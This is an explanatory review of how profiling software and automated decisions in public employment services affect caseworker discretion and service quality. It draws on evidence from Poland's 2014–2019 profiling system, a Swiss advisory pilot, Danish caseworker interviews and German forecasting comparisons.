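# Automated Decisions, Caseworker Discretion and the Quality of Public Employment Services

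## What do employment agencies automate, and what would count as better service?

A public employment service is the public agency, or a contractor working for it, that registers unemployed people, advises them on finding work and assigns them to support. This support is mostly labour market programmes, which provide job search assistance, training courses or subsidised work. Some services also pay unemployment benefit or check that recipients meet its conditions. In 2026 the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and its partners examined nearly 80 countries and found that only 38% offer a full range of services with both income support and labour market programmes.

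Caseworkers, whom many agencies call "counsellors" or "advisers", deal with jobseekers directly. They assess each person and decide or recommend what to do next. For a long time they relied mainly on an interview and their own experience, but over the past few decades agencies have added software to this work. An automated decision system, defined broadly, is any software that makes, recommends or constrains a decision about a jobseeker. Examples range from an advisory score on a caseworker's screen to a benefit sanction issued without human approval. Much of this software limits what caseworkers can decide themselves. Supporters expect this to make decisions fairer and quicker, while critics expect it to make them cruder, and the two groups often mean different things by good service.

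### From registration to benefit checks

Suppose a 54-year-old warehouse worker loses her job and goes to her public employment service (PES). She first registers, giving her work history, education and the kind of job she wants. Jobseekers can increasingly do this at home. Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in PES*, surveyed 32 European PES and found that registration was fully digital in five, including those of France and Norway, and entirely face to face only in Romania's. The others mix the two.

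A caseworker or a computer then has to assess how far she is from a job. In statistical profiling, a model uses the records of past jobseekers to estimate how likely a person with her age, schooling and work history is to find work, or to stay unemployed, within a set period. The Australian version, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, turns a jobseeker's answers into an estimated probability of long-term unemployment, and that estimate largely determines how much support she can get, as Considine, McGann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* European practice varies widely. Profiling is entirely digital in Estonia. In Norway the computer proposes a category and a counsellor must confirm it, while Dutch counsellors may adjust a digital profile after talking to the jobseeker. The Czech, Finnish, Hungarian and Romanian services told Jalvingh and colleagues that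 they still did all their profiling in person.

The assessment matters because an assignment rule connects its result to a service. For example, a jobseeker below a certain probability might get a personal adviser and a place on a course, while one above it gets a login for the website. These rules attract less attention than the models, perhaps because a rule may be no more than a table in a case management system, but without one a score doesn't affect the service a jobseeker gets. In Flanders and Portugal the software goes further and recommends either job matching or further training. When Considine and colleagues wrote, advisers there could still accept or override the recommendation. An override is any decision by a caseworker that departs from what the system recommends.

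In the weeks that follow, the warehouse worker has an action plan to keep to, some meetings or calls, and a stream of suggested vacancies. Jobseekers may use digital self-service at this stage, meaning online registration, planning, reporting and advice without a caseworker. In Norway, people who register receive a digitally generated activity plan with a chat function, and their counsellor can open the plan too. Career guidance has remained the most personal part of the job. Fifteen of the 32 European services give it entirely or mostly in person, and only Sweden's gives it mostly online.

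Finally, agencies automate checks on whether people meet the conditions of their benefit. People on benefits usually have to apply for jobs, attend meetings and report on both, and software can count applications and compare dates. In the online service that Australia planned to roll out from mid-2022, jobseekers assessed as job-ready would manage all this through a dashboard. The system would use pre-set rules to generate their job plans. If they failed to report on time, it would automatically add demerit points, with sanctions at fixed thresholds.

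Nineteen of the 32 European services said that they use artificial intelligence, but this number is a poor measure of how far they automate decisions. The uses they reported include a careers chatbot in Austria and a program in Luxembourg that extracts skills from vacancy texts. A simple cut-off in an assignment rule can reduce a caseworker's discretion more than either.

### Discretion, and where it goes

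Discretion here means a caseworker's freedom to choose among permitted decisions in an individual case. The idea owes most to the political scientist Michael Lipsky, whose *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) dealt with schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and similar agencies, where frontline workers have wide discretion over benefits and public sanctions. They have this discretion partly because no rulebook covers every case. A law may require jobseekers to accept suitable work, for example, but a caseworker has to decide whether a night shift forty kilometres away is suitable for a father of small children. Frontline workers also have discretion because they have too many clients. They are supposed to respond to each person individually, but they develop routines for handling people in bulk, and these routines, in Lipsky's words, "effectively become the public policies they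 carry out".

Lipsky thought that at best the routines let officials deal with the public fairly and thoughtfully, and that at worst officials give in to favouritism and stereotypes. But he also held that such work needs "judgement that cannot be programmed", in a passage that Considine and colleagues take up.

Some agencies had already programmed their decisions into computers by the turn of the century. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened in the Dutch student grant system. Officials once judged each applicant individually. They rang students to ask how they were getting on and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car could decide that the student did not need a grant.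 Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Under a 1986 law, the computer made the decisions alone, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

Bovens and Zouridis start from the street-level bureaucracy, in which officials handle cases in full and computers only keep the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still have a part in each case, but they work through templates and decision trees that steer the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody deals with an individual case unless the citizen complains, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer questions about it.

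Automation shifts discretion to the people who decide how a vague legal term becomes code. Bovens and Zouridis regard these system designers, and the legal and technical staff around them, as the new policy makers. In the student grant system, an administrative court rejected the way they had turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. Automation removed the official who held a car against a student, but it also removed the official who would have noticed that a rule made no sense for a particular person. Bovens and Zouridis see a new kind of arbitrariness in this loss, caused by rigidity rather than partiality. Their remedies include hardship clauses, which let people bring in circumstances that the algorithm leaves out.

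Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to agencies that process thousands of cases within a legal framework, and they expected automation to come most easily where the law has an if/then form. Benefit conditions largely have that form. For example, a jobseeker who doesn't report by Friday isn't paid. Choosing a training course for a 54-year-old does not, because the law can do little more than state a goal and the interests to weigh. The same employment service may therefore work at system level when it sanctions people and at street level when it advises them, which would fit the fact that face-to-face career guidance persists in Europe.

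Researchers now use the term digital discretion for the ways information technology shapes, or takes over, judgement that officials used to exercise alone. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, study automated decisions on social assistance in the Swedish town of Trelleborg and treat discretion there as shared between people and software. One therefore has to go through the process step by step to find out which parts of the decision each makes.

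Two rival expectations recur in this literature, which Buffat (2015) named in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*. According to the curtailment thesis, technology reduces or eliminates frontline discretion. Technology instead gives frontline workers and citizens additional resources for action, according to the enablement thesis.

Neither thesis is itself a claim about the quality of service. If the curtailment thesis is right, decisions on similar cases should become more alike. This would help people who would otherwise have met a prejudiced official but harm those with unusual cases, because mistakes should be concentrated among people whose circumstances the data miss. If the enablement thesis is right, caseworkers should make better choices with the software than without it, their overrides should on average improve decisions, and jobseekers should come to meetings better informed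 and readier to argue. Both theses could hold in the same office, since software might limit a caseworker's choice of who gets training while also providing a far better list of vacancies to discuss.

Putri and Syahrina (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, draw a further possibility, the continuation thesis, from more recent work. Under this thesis, officials adjust, ignore or work around the system's recommendations and go on judging much as before. If so, service should change little, apart from the time spent on workarounds.

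### A score of 0.35

Suppose the model gives the warehouse worker a probability of 0.35 of finding a job within six months, and the agency has set a cut-off at 0.40. If the model is accurate, about 35 in every 100 jobseekers with the same data will find one in that time. Jobseekers below the cut-off get intensive support, with fortnightly meetings and a compulsory job search course, and those above it use the website. In the interview, her caseworker learns that a former manager has promised her a job at a depot that opens in seven weeks. The model has no data on this promise. The caseworker puts her chances nearer 0.9 and would rather give the place on the course to somebody else.

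Under an advisory design, he picks the other option and moves on. The score may still have helped if it prompted him to ask how firm the promise was.

Where overrides need approval, a caseworker must write a justification and wait for a supervisor to agree before departing from the software's recommendation. If this takes 25 minutes and people are waiting, he will do it only when a great deal depends on it. The agency's records will then contain few overrides, making caseworkers seem to agree with the software more than they do.

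Under a binding design, she goes on the course regardless of any promise. The caseworker still has some discretion over how he runs the meetings. If he enters the data himself, he also has some over how he records her answers, and a slightly generous description of her work experience might raise the score to 0.41.

Putri and Syahrina use a scheme by the researcher Boos that sorts systems by how much they leave to people. Preparing systems supply information, suggesting systems recommend a decision that a person must approve or override, offloading systems act unless a person steps in, and superseding systems act with no person involved. Under this scheme, the advisory and approval designs are both suggesting systems, and only the binding design is superseding. For the warehouse worker, though, the advisory and approval designs could easily differ more from each other than the approval and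 binding designs do, because the burden an override places on the caseworker matters about as much as whether the rules permit it. Actual systems seldom match a type exactly. Poland's former profiling system and the Swedish profiling tool, for example, both left caseworkers limited room to depart from the result.

The system's designers, not the caseworkers, chose the cut-off of 0.40, which is designers' discretion in the sense of Bovens and Zouridis. If the agency ran short of course places and lowered the cut-off to 0.33, she would be moved to the website even though her score and prospects had not changed. The caseworker could also be wrong. Promised jobs sometimes fall through, and if hers did, the binding design would have served her better than his judgement.

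### Five measures of service

Much of the research concerns officials more than the people they serve. Johansson (2025), in *Research on digital discretion*, reviewed 168 articles and criticised the field for a short-sighted focus on how individual street-level bureaucrats handle changing technology. Whether jobseekers are better off is a separate question with at least five parts.

The most obvious measure of better service is whether people find work, how soon, how long it lasts and what it pays, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Agencies' own targets also tend to focus on employment. Eleven of the services that Jalvingh and colleagues surveyed named reducing or avoiding long-term unemployment among their main objectives for 2025, and eight named moves from the register into employment. Only four mentioned sustainable employment. A service that pushes people into the first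 available job can do well on early exits from the register but badly on later outcomes. One that pressures people to stop claiming benefits may shrink its register without finding work for anybody.

Targeting means matching support to the people who ought to have it, and an agency must choose how to decide who they are. It can go by unemployment risk, the probability that a jobseeker stays unemployed without any programme, or by responsiveness, the amount a programme raises that jobseeker's chance of work (economists call this the treatment effect). Suppose a course raises one man's chance of a job from 0.20 to 0.22 and another's from 0.50 to 0.65. The first man has the higher risk, but he gains only two percentage points from the course, while the second gains 15. The usual profiling score measures only risk, so an agency can follow it exactly and still send people on courses that do them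 little good.

Equal treatment means that people in the same circumstances get the same decision whichever caseworker they see, and that mistakes do not fall more heavily on some groups, such as migrants or older workers, than on others. Software can make decisions consistent and still make more mistakes about some groups, because a flawed model repeats the same mistake for everyone with the same data.

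Time and attention covers both how long a caseworker spends with a jobseeker and how the caseworker uses that time. Half an hour of work on a CV helps the jobseeker more than half an hour of watching the caseworker fill in fields on a screen.

Client empowerment, finally, is a jobseeker's practical ability to understand, influence and challenge what the service does. A right of appeal adds very little if nobody can find it or if an appeal takes longer than the benefit lasts. The framework that Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen adapt from an earlier review lists empowered citizens, who participate in decisions about their own cases, among the effects that governments want from technology in this field. Agencies' routine data hold little on empowerment. The closest measure is the satisfaction survey, a rough substitute at best, and four of the 32 European services don't run one for jobseekers.

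A single change can improve some of these measures and worsen others. Suppose an office has 400 jobseekers and 200 hours of caseworker time a month, or half an hour each. Software identifies 300 people who will probably find work by themselves, and the office moves them to self-service. The other 100 now get two hours each, four times what they had. They receive much more attention, and targeting improves too if the extra hours help them. Many of the 300 may also be content. Considine and colleagues point out that online services save travel and waiting, can fit around part-time work or childcare, and spare people appointments that they find degrading. But suppose 30 of the 300 cannot manage the website, so they miss reporting deadlines, lose benefits and have no caseworker to call. Client empowerment has fallen for them, and if most are recent migrants or people near retirement, equal treatment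 has worsened as well. None of these changes affects average caseworker time per jobseeker, which is still half an hour and is the figure most likely to appear in the agency's annual report.

Whether the office now gives better service depends on how heavily the losses of the 30 should count against the gains of the 100, and collecting more data will not settle that.

### Automation rarely comes alone

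If the ministry then notices the hours that self-service has freed and cuts 150 of the 200 hours, the 100 people in intensive support are back to half an hour each. A researcher who compares their time before and after the reform will conclude that automation made no difference, even though it freed many hours that the budget cut then removed.

The effect of lost discretion is even harder to see. Suppose an agency makes its profiling binding and closes a third of its offices in the same year, and the share of jobseekers who find work within six months falls from 40% to 37%. The binding rules might have caused the whole fall, or they might have raised the share by two percentage points while the closures lowered it by five. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

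Such bundles are common. Jalvingh and colleagues report that between March 2023 and March 2025, 18 of the 32 European services went through substantial reforms, from new computer systems to a change of institution, and 20 ended the period with fewer staff. Spending in constant prices has fallen fairly steadily since 2010 and reached a new low in 2023. A country that automated in these years therefore probably changed something else as well, though these figures don't link the staff cuts to software. Nordic Labour Journal reports in *Nordic employment services adopt AI in reform drive* that all five Nordic countries are adopting artificial intelligence and four are also rolling out extensive reforms. Strained service may also be a cause of automation rather than a result, if agencies automate because caseloads have grown and money is short.

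Australian advisers had probably lost much of their discretion before algorithms took over from them. Australia contracted out its whole employment service in 1998 and privatised it fully in 2003, long before it began to pilot the online service in 2018. Considine and colleagues treat contracts and payment by results as earlier attempts to control frontline discretion. From 2003 staff also had to record every dealing with a client in a prescribed computer system, and records of that kind let administrators check decisions at any time. The online service removed both the advisers' remaining discretion and human contact, which jobseekers may miss even if they had gained little from the discretion.

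Separating these effects requires comparing jobseekers whose caseworkers had different amounts of discretion but who otherwise differ little. An agency could create such groups by random assignment, letting some caseworkers override the system and requiring others to follow it, with the same offices, software and budget for everyone. Researchers can more easily compare people with scores just either side of a cut-off, at 0.39 and 0.41, who are nearly alike but receive different services. This comparison measures how intensive support affects people near the cut-off, but not whether caseworkers who were free to choose would have picked the people it helps most.

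## Do automated systems actually take discretion away from caseworkers?

A caseworker may have every right to depart from the software's result and still hardly ever do so. Formal discretion is what the rules allow, such as changing a jobseeker's profile. Discretion in use is what the caseworker can exercise in practice, given the caseload, the duty to justify departures and the wishes of managers. If an override takes the warehouse worker's caseworker 25 minutes, he has about as much formal discretion as under an advisory design, but much less discretion in use. Discretion in use can also exceed formal discretion, because a caseworker who enters the data may have more influence over the result than the rules give him.

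The evidence on both is unusually full for Poland because a campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, went to court and made the labour ministry disclose how its profiling system worked.

### Poland's 24 questions

Before a 2014 reform, Polish caseworkers gave places on labour market programmes to people in broad groups named in law, such as the long-term unemployed, the young and single parents. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that these groups covered around 90% of the unemployed just before the reform, but that less than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on any programme in 2011. The law therefore left caseworkers to choose a few people from a very large group. Critics said that these choices were opaque, varied between districts and favoured people with better skills.

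From 2014 to 2019 every office had to use a questionnaire with 24 questions instead. The software answered eight of them from existing records, including age, sex, education and past refusals of suitable work. The caseworker answered the other 16 in an interview by picking from fixed lists, and the software gave no profile until all 24 were answered.

In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning lower "employability". People who said they had registered mainly to receive suitable job offers got 0 points, while those who wanted unemployment benefit got 2, health insurance 4, and a pre-retirement benefit 8. Anyone who thought the agency should find them work got 7. Being a woman added one point.

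The software sorted the points into two categories, by how far the person was from finding work and how ready they were to take it up. It then weighted the points and compared the result with fixed thresholds to assign a profile, which determined what the person could ask for and what the office could demand.

| Profile | Total points | Access to programmes | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 22 | Mainly job placement; some other services if the office could justify them | Job search, with sanctions |
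| II | 23 to 59 | The full range, including training and subsidised work, as far as money allowed | Job search and participation, with sanctions |
| III | 60 or more | No regular programmes; only special or outsourced ones, which offices rarely ran | None |

People in profile III could get almost no support, and there may have been between 300,000 and 400,000 of them a year. Their one advantage was that they didn't have to look for work to keep the free health insurance that came with registration.

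This only looked like statistical profiling. Nobody had used past records to estimate how likely people with given answers were to find a job. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. A caseworker who doubted a profile often had good reason to.

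### How often caseworkers said no

The ministry called the software's result a recommendation. Caseworkers could change any profile they disagreed with, and the ministry's handbook told them to consider doing so when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. Yet caseworkers changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to official data in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. Ignorance of the option cannot explain the low rate, since 49.3% of caseworkers had changed a profile at least once. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, drawing on later work, put the share of changed profiles below 4%.

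Accepting a profile took no effort, but to change one the caseworker had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. The system recorded every change and displayed a green warning to that effect. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per caseworker. The profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December of that year, and in 2015 69% of interviews took four minutes at most, which leaves about 15 seconds per question. Spending three minutes on a justification would have nearly doubled the length of such an interview.

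Few overrides could also mean that caseworkers agreed with the profiles, as some evidently did. The office staff who helped to develop the questionnaire believed that most people in profile III had registered for health insurance or other entitlements and had little interest in work. But *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which drew on interviews, documents and statistics, found that even caseworkers who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it. The cases without an override therefore include some where the caseworker agreed with the profile and some where the caseworker disagreed but left it unchanged, and official data cannot separate the two.

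### Choosing the answers

Caseworkers could also influence the profile through how they asked the questions and which answers they ticked, and this did not show up in the statistics. The ministry feared that jobseekers would manipulate the result, so it advised caseworkers to hide the lists of answers from them. Jobseekers replied in their own words to what sounded like open questions, and the caseworker then matched each reply to a box. Some caseworkers only read the questions out, while others explained them at length. Some may have skipped a question because they thought they already knew the answer.

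Many replies did not fit the listed answers. One question asked what the person was ready to do to improve their chances, and the options included moving abroad and commuting for more than an hour and a half each way. People tend to say they would do such things if the pay were good enough. The list had no option for a conditional yes, so the caseworker had to decide whether to count it as a sign of readiness.

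Another question, about what made it hard for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers. Neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them, although jobseekers mentioned both repeatedly. Caseworkers told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they dealt with homeless clients. One ticked "too much competition" if the only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another asked further questions until a listed problem, such as poor health, turned up. A third approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

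Small changes of this kind could move people from one profile to another. Suppose a man has 61 points, just inside profile III, and has told his caseworker that he registered for the insurance and that the agency should find him a job. Those two answers account for 11 points. If the caseworker asks a little more and records that he wants job offers and could find work with some support, his score falls to 50 (leaving the weights aside) and he may apply for training.

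Caseworkers kept part of their discretion, but in a form that was harder to check. Under the old system, they sorted jobseekers into groups that the law defined, though loosely. Under the new one, no law governed how they turned a jobseeker's answer into a ticked box, and the jobseeker could not see which box they had chosen. One man told the researchers that he had not known he was being profiled, or what his profile was. The reform was meant to standardise assessment across the country, and it did apply the same formula to every set of recorded answers. But two people in the same situation could still get different profiles because their caseworkers had asked or heard different things.

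This fits the continuation thesis better than the view that automation simply curtails discretion, but only in part. A caseworker could steer somebody towards a profile, but nobody could give a person in profile III an ordinary training course, even when it would clearly have helped.

### Pressures on the person in the loop

Governments often keep a person in the process to guard against software mistakes. Research on why this fails had concentrated on cognitive limits, such as a tendency to rely too heavily on what a computer proposes. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, argues that the setting matters too. It identifies four types of factor that shape how frontline staff oversee an algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

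The Polish evidence contains examples of each. Policy made the profile decisive for access to programmes and let the ministry inspect departures from it. Caseloads and managers are organisational factors, and the earlier study with Zieleńska describes local managers as intermediaries between the policy and their staff. Professionalism presumably includes whether caseworkers regard the assessment as their own decision, one they must answer for, or as the computer's. The technology required an answer to every question and displayed its warning just as a caseworker was about to disagree.

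If caseworkers defer to software because people generally trust computers too much, training might help. If they defer because they have four minutes per decision and must write a justification for any override, training them to spot errors will mostly help them notice mistakes that they still won't correct. An agency that wants real oversight would then have to spend money on it, by cutting caseloads or making overrides easier. Sweden's service has instead made overrides harder by requiring approval for them.

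This evidence does not show how much each factor contributed, because all Polish offices got the same software at once and no group of caseworkers used it without logging or written justifications. The interviews make it plausible that these requirements discouraged overrides, but they do not show whether the override rate would otherwise have been 5% or 30%.

### Who took the decisions instead

Bovens and Zouridis expected system designers to gain the discretion that frontline staff lose. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur tested this in Poland by comparing the algorithm with the law it was meant to implement and tracing who caused the differences. They used internal ministry papers, interviews with twelve participants and a discussion with the people responsible for the system.

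The differences were large. The statute said only that the help should be appropriate to a person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors, including the person's "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", but did not weight them, and the courts later interpreted it as requiring case-by-case judgement. The questionnaire turned this readiness into a list of things a person might agree to do. One was taking work without a contract, which contradicts the Polish Labour Code, and the ministry's handbook treated agreement as a sign of a good attitude.

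The designers had also adjusted the formula to put 20% of the unemployed in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. An internal report cited "practical, economic and strategic considerations" for this. In 2015, after the law had passed, the ministry changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. It estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Neither parliament nor the public heard about the change. A person could gain or lose access to training without any change in their circumstances, as the warehouse worker would if her agency moved its cut-off.

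The formula did not hit its targets exactly. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that about a third of the unemployed were in profile III, well above either figure. This may be because people in that profile stayed on the register longer.

Programmers had little to do with these choices. Officials from the ministry's labour market department and staff from eight local offices wrote the questions and the first scores through what participants described as brainstorming and disputes. A statistician joined later, only to improve the questionnaire and make the formula yield the chosen proportions. The team did most of its work before there was a statute to translate into code. The first version of the algorithm was ready in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law, and one participant recalled doing some things "a bit in the dark" because the draft was secret.

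The ministry had reasons to prefer software to legislation. Poland had handed its employment offices to local government in 2000, so the ministry could no longer tell them whom to put on programmes, but it could develop the computer system they all used. The profiles also let it cut the priority group from about 90% of the unemployed to 60%, and later 70%, without announcing that there was too little money for the rest. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur conclude that an algorithm can give ministers and senior administrators a way to avoid blame for unpopular decisions, a possibility that the focus on programmers had obscured.

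How far this holds elsewhere depends partly on the technology. Poland's formula was a points table that officials could draw up themselves. With a machine-learning model, statisticians choose the data and the method, and an outside contractor may do the work, so more of the discretion could well sit where Bovens and Zouridis expected it. But somebody still has to decide how many people will get help, and that is a budget decision whichever model produces the scores.

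The officials did not take away all of the caseworkers' discretion either. If there had still been 13 programme places for every 100 unemployed people, and all of them had gone to the 60 people in profile II, about one in five of those people would have got a place, compared with about one in seven when 90 were eligible. Caseworkers would still have turned away most of the people whom the software had made eligible. They still chose among those people, and the same reform gave them a new motive in choosing by tying extra money for offices and bonuses for staff to results. Offices tended to give the places to more promising candidates.

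The system ended for reasons that had little to do with caseworkers' discretion. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the statute, rather than a ministerial regulation, should have specified which personal data profiling could use. The Supreme Audit Office found that excluding people in profile III from programmes was "discriminating". A new government withdrew profiling in 2019.

### Advice that Swiss caseworkers could ignore

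Switzerland had earlier tried the opposite approach, using software that caseworkers did not have to follow. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) evaluates the pilot, which ran in 21 employment offices in 2005. Swiss caseworkers had full discretion over programmes, and a jobseeker who refused one could lose benefits. Several evaluations had found that the programmes did little good or even some harm, and the government hoped they would work better if caseworkers chose the right people for them.

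The software predicted how many of the next twelve months each jobseeker would spend in stable employment, meaning a job that lasts at least three months. It made a separate prediction for each type of programme and for starting none for the time being, using the records of 460,442 people who had registered between 2001 and 2003. For one jobseeker, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a course on job search and personality. It marked in green the options that were statistically better than the others, marked the worst in red, and updated the figures every two weeks. These comparisons were meant to capture how a jobseeker would respond to each programme, unlike a score for unemployment risk.

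The researchers gave a random half of the regular caseworkers in each office an hour's introduction and access to the predictions through a website. They calculated the same predictions for the other half's clients but did not show these caseworkers the results. This showed how often caseworkers would pick the recommended option without seeing the predictions.

Caseworkers with access looked up the predictions for only 37% of their jobseekers, and 21 of the 142 never looked at any. In Geneva hardly anyone used the website, and random assignment also seems to have broken down there, so the main results exclude the canton.

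Access to the software made no difference to where caseworkers sent jobseekers. Within 90 days of the first prediction, caseworkers' decisions matched the software's top option for 12% of jobseekers and one of its best options for 29%, both with and without access.

The predictions might still have influenced the caseworkers who opened them. Simply comparing jobseekers whose predictions were opened with the rest would be misleading, because caseworkers opened them more often for certain people, particularly those with several recent spells of unemployment. Behncke and colleagues therefore used the random assignment of caseworkers to isolate the effect of looking at the predictions. They found no sign that looking generally led caseworkers to follow the advice.

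Nor did they find a clear effect on employment. It would be easy to read this as a verdict on the software, but the pilot could not deliver one. If the predictions help only by changing which programme people get, then roughly:

effect of access on employment = increase in the share of jobseekers who get a recommended option × average gain from getting it

The increase was 29% minus 29%, or zero. Multiplying it by the effect of the recommended options therefore gives zero, whether those options would have added three months of work, added nothing or done harm. The pilot was a sound test of whether caseworkers take optional advice from a new tool, and it found that they did not, but it did not show whether the advice was good.

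The control group's decisions differed clearly from the recommendations, so caseworkers had not already been making the same choices on their own. Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers were overconfident in their own experience, or saw the tool as a threat to their future autonomy. In Canada, caseworkers' fears for their jobs had helped to stop a comparable system before anyone used it in the field. Outright hostility cannot fully explain what happened in Switzerland, however, because caseworkers who had said they were unwilling to take part were removed before the draw.

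Some of them may have had better reasons. In a survey about clients with low qualifications, around 40% of Swiss caseworkers named improving the client's personal situation as their main goal, 35% long-term reintegration and 25% rapid reintegration. The tool counted months of work in the coming year, which did not measure what most of them were trying to achieve. Caseworkers also knew about waiting lists and local shortages of places, which the predictions left out. For the government, the caseworkers' goals were part of the problem, since Swiss law puts rapid reintegration first and gives no weight to personal wellbeing.

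Behncke and colleagues conclude that giving caseworkers full discretion is unlikely to work, at least in a pilot, and propose paying them a bonus for following the recommendations during a trial. They do not recommend taking the choice away, because this could destroy caseworkers' motivation and would waste their knowledge of their clients.

### Why the Polish tool bound and the Swiss one did not

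The formal rules would not have predicted this difference, since both countries left the last word to the caseworker.

| | Poland, 2014–2019 | Switzerland, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal power to depart from the result | Yes | Yes |
| If the caseworker did nothing | The software's profile took effect | The prediction stayed unread |
| Cost of departing | A written justification and a logged change | None |
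| What happened | Caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of profiles | Choices were the same with and without access |

Caseworkers in Poland had to make an effort to disagree with the software, while those in Switzerland had to make an effort even to see its recommendation. In both countries they mostly did what took the least work. The systems also differed in what they decided, since Poland's assigned profiles and the Swiss one recommended courses. Poland's was also national and permanent, whereas Swiss caseworkers knew theirs was a trial. Two cases cannot show that the default was decisive, but here it is a better guide to whether caseworkers followed the software than the word "advisory".

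A tool that is binding under the rules can still leave caseworkers with discretion. In Poland, profiling was compulsory and a profile had legal consequences, but a caseworker who had already made up his mind about a homeless client could arrange for the profile to match. Caseworkers in Flanders have also made limited use of algorithmic assignment. How much discretion a system removes depends on what caseworkers must do to disagree with it and who controls the data, as well as on what the regulation says.

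### What Danish caseworkers wanted from a score

Caseworkers may also welcome software if it strengthens their position. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, asked Danish caseworkers which of their decisions artificial intelligence might support, which it might take over and which it should leave alone. In autumn 2019 they organised a workshop with the Danish social workers' association for about 35 caseworkers from different public services. They then interviewed five caseworkers who specialised in job placement, conducted four telephone interviews and spent nine hours observing.

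The caseworkers saw two uses for such support. It could back up a request to management when a case needed extra resources, and it could strengthen the reasons they gave a jobseeker for choosing a particular programme. In both situations the caseworker has already formed a view and needs something to help persuade another person. This comes close to the enablement thesis.

Caseworkers were less sure about the tool that Denmark actually had. The national labour market agency had introduced a prediction of newly unemployed people's risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers struggled to understand it, and neither they nor the jobseekers were clear about its value. A caseworker who cannot explain a score will find it hard to use it in an argument with a manager or to know when to set it aside.

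Flügge and colleagues also question the assumption behind most discussions of discretion, that a single caseworker decides alone. Before a meeting, a Danish caseworker may have to piece together a colleague's notes, a doctor's description of an illness and papers from a trade union. An earlier study they cite found such information spread over more than 20 computer systems and organisations. Caseworkers work out together what a document means or whether it arrived in time, and they depend on what others chose to write down. Yet the computer system records the decision as one person's work. Software built on that record might advise individual caseworkers well enough but still disrupt the discussions with colleagues in which they settle difficult cases.

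The study is small, and much of it concerns what caseworkers thought a tool could do for them. It cannot show how they would behave when using one, and the Swiss pilot gives some reason for caution about that. Caseworkers hoped a tool would help them persuade managers, but a manager who accepts a high risk score as grounds for extra money can also cite a low one as grounds for refusing it. The caseworker would then have to argue against the score as well as convince the manager about the client.

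## Who is better at choosing which jobseekers should get help?

Swiss caseworkers ignored their software's advice, while Polish caseworkers rarely changed the profiles their software produced. Whether this hurt jobseekers depends on whether caseworkers or software would have chosen better. Choosing involves both predicting jobseekers' risk of staying unemployed and judging how much a particular programme would help them. A caseworker may correctly see that a client has poor prospects without knowing whether a computer course would improve them. Researchers have compared people with software on both tasks, but predictions are much easier to check than choices of programme.

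### Predicting who will stay unemployed

*Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compares three forecasts of whether each of 1,158 people in Germany, newly unemployed in 2012 and early 2013, would find a job within about six months. The jobseekers gave a probability between 0 and 100 in a telephone interview four to six weeks after becoming unemployed. Their caseworkers had already recorded a yes or a no during routine profiling at a first meeting, which lasts about 50 minutes. The third forecast came from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the results of many decision trees built on different samples of past cases. The researchers trained it on the records of people who had become unemployed in the same five regions a year earlier.

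| Forecast by | Share expected to find a job | Share of forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 67% | 64.7% |
| Jobseekers | almost 80% | 63.0% |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% |

Just over 53% of the jobseekers found a job, so predicting that everyone would find one would have been right in 53% of cases. The caseworkers predicted almost exactly how many people would find a job but were often wrong about which ones. The software's predictions were right more often than theirs by five percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of this size.

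The forecasters also made different mistakes. Nearly half of the jobseekers were completely certain of finding work in time, so they seldom failed to predict a job that did come but often expected one that didn't. Caseworkers were the least likely to expect a job for somebody who then stayed unemployed. An agency most concerned about leaving such people without support might therefore prefer the caseworkers' forecasts. But much of the caseworkers' advantage came from pessimism. Van den Berg and colleagues also set the software's cut-off so that, like the caseworkers, it wrongly forecast a job for about 43% of the people who stayed unemployed. The software then identified 72% of those who found work, compared with 60% for the caseworkers.

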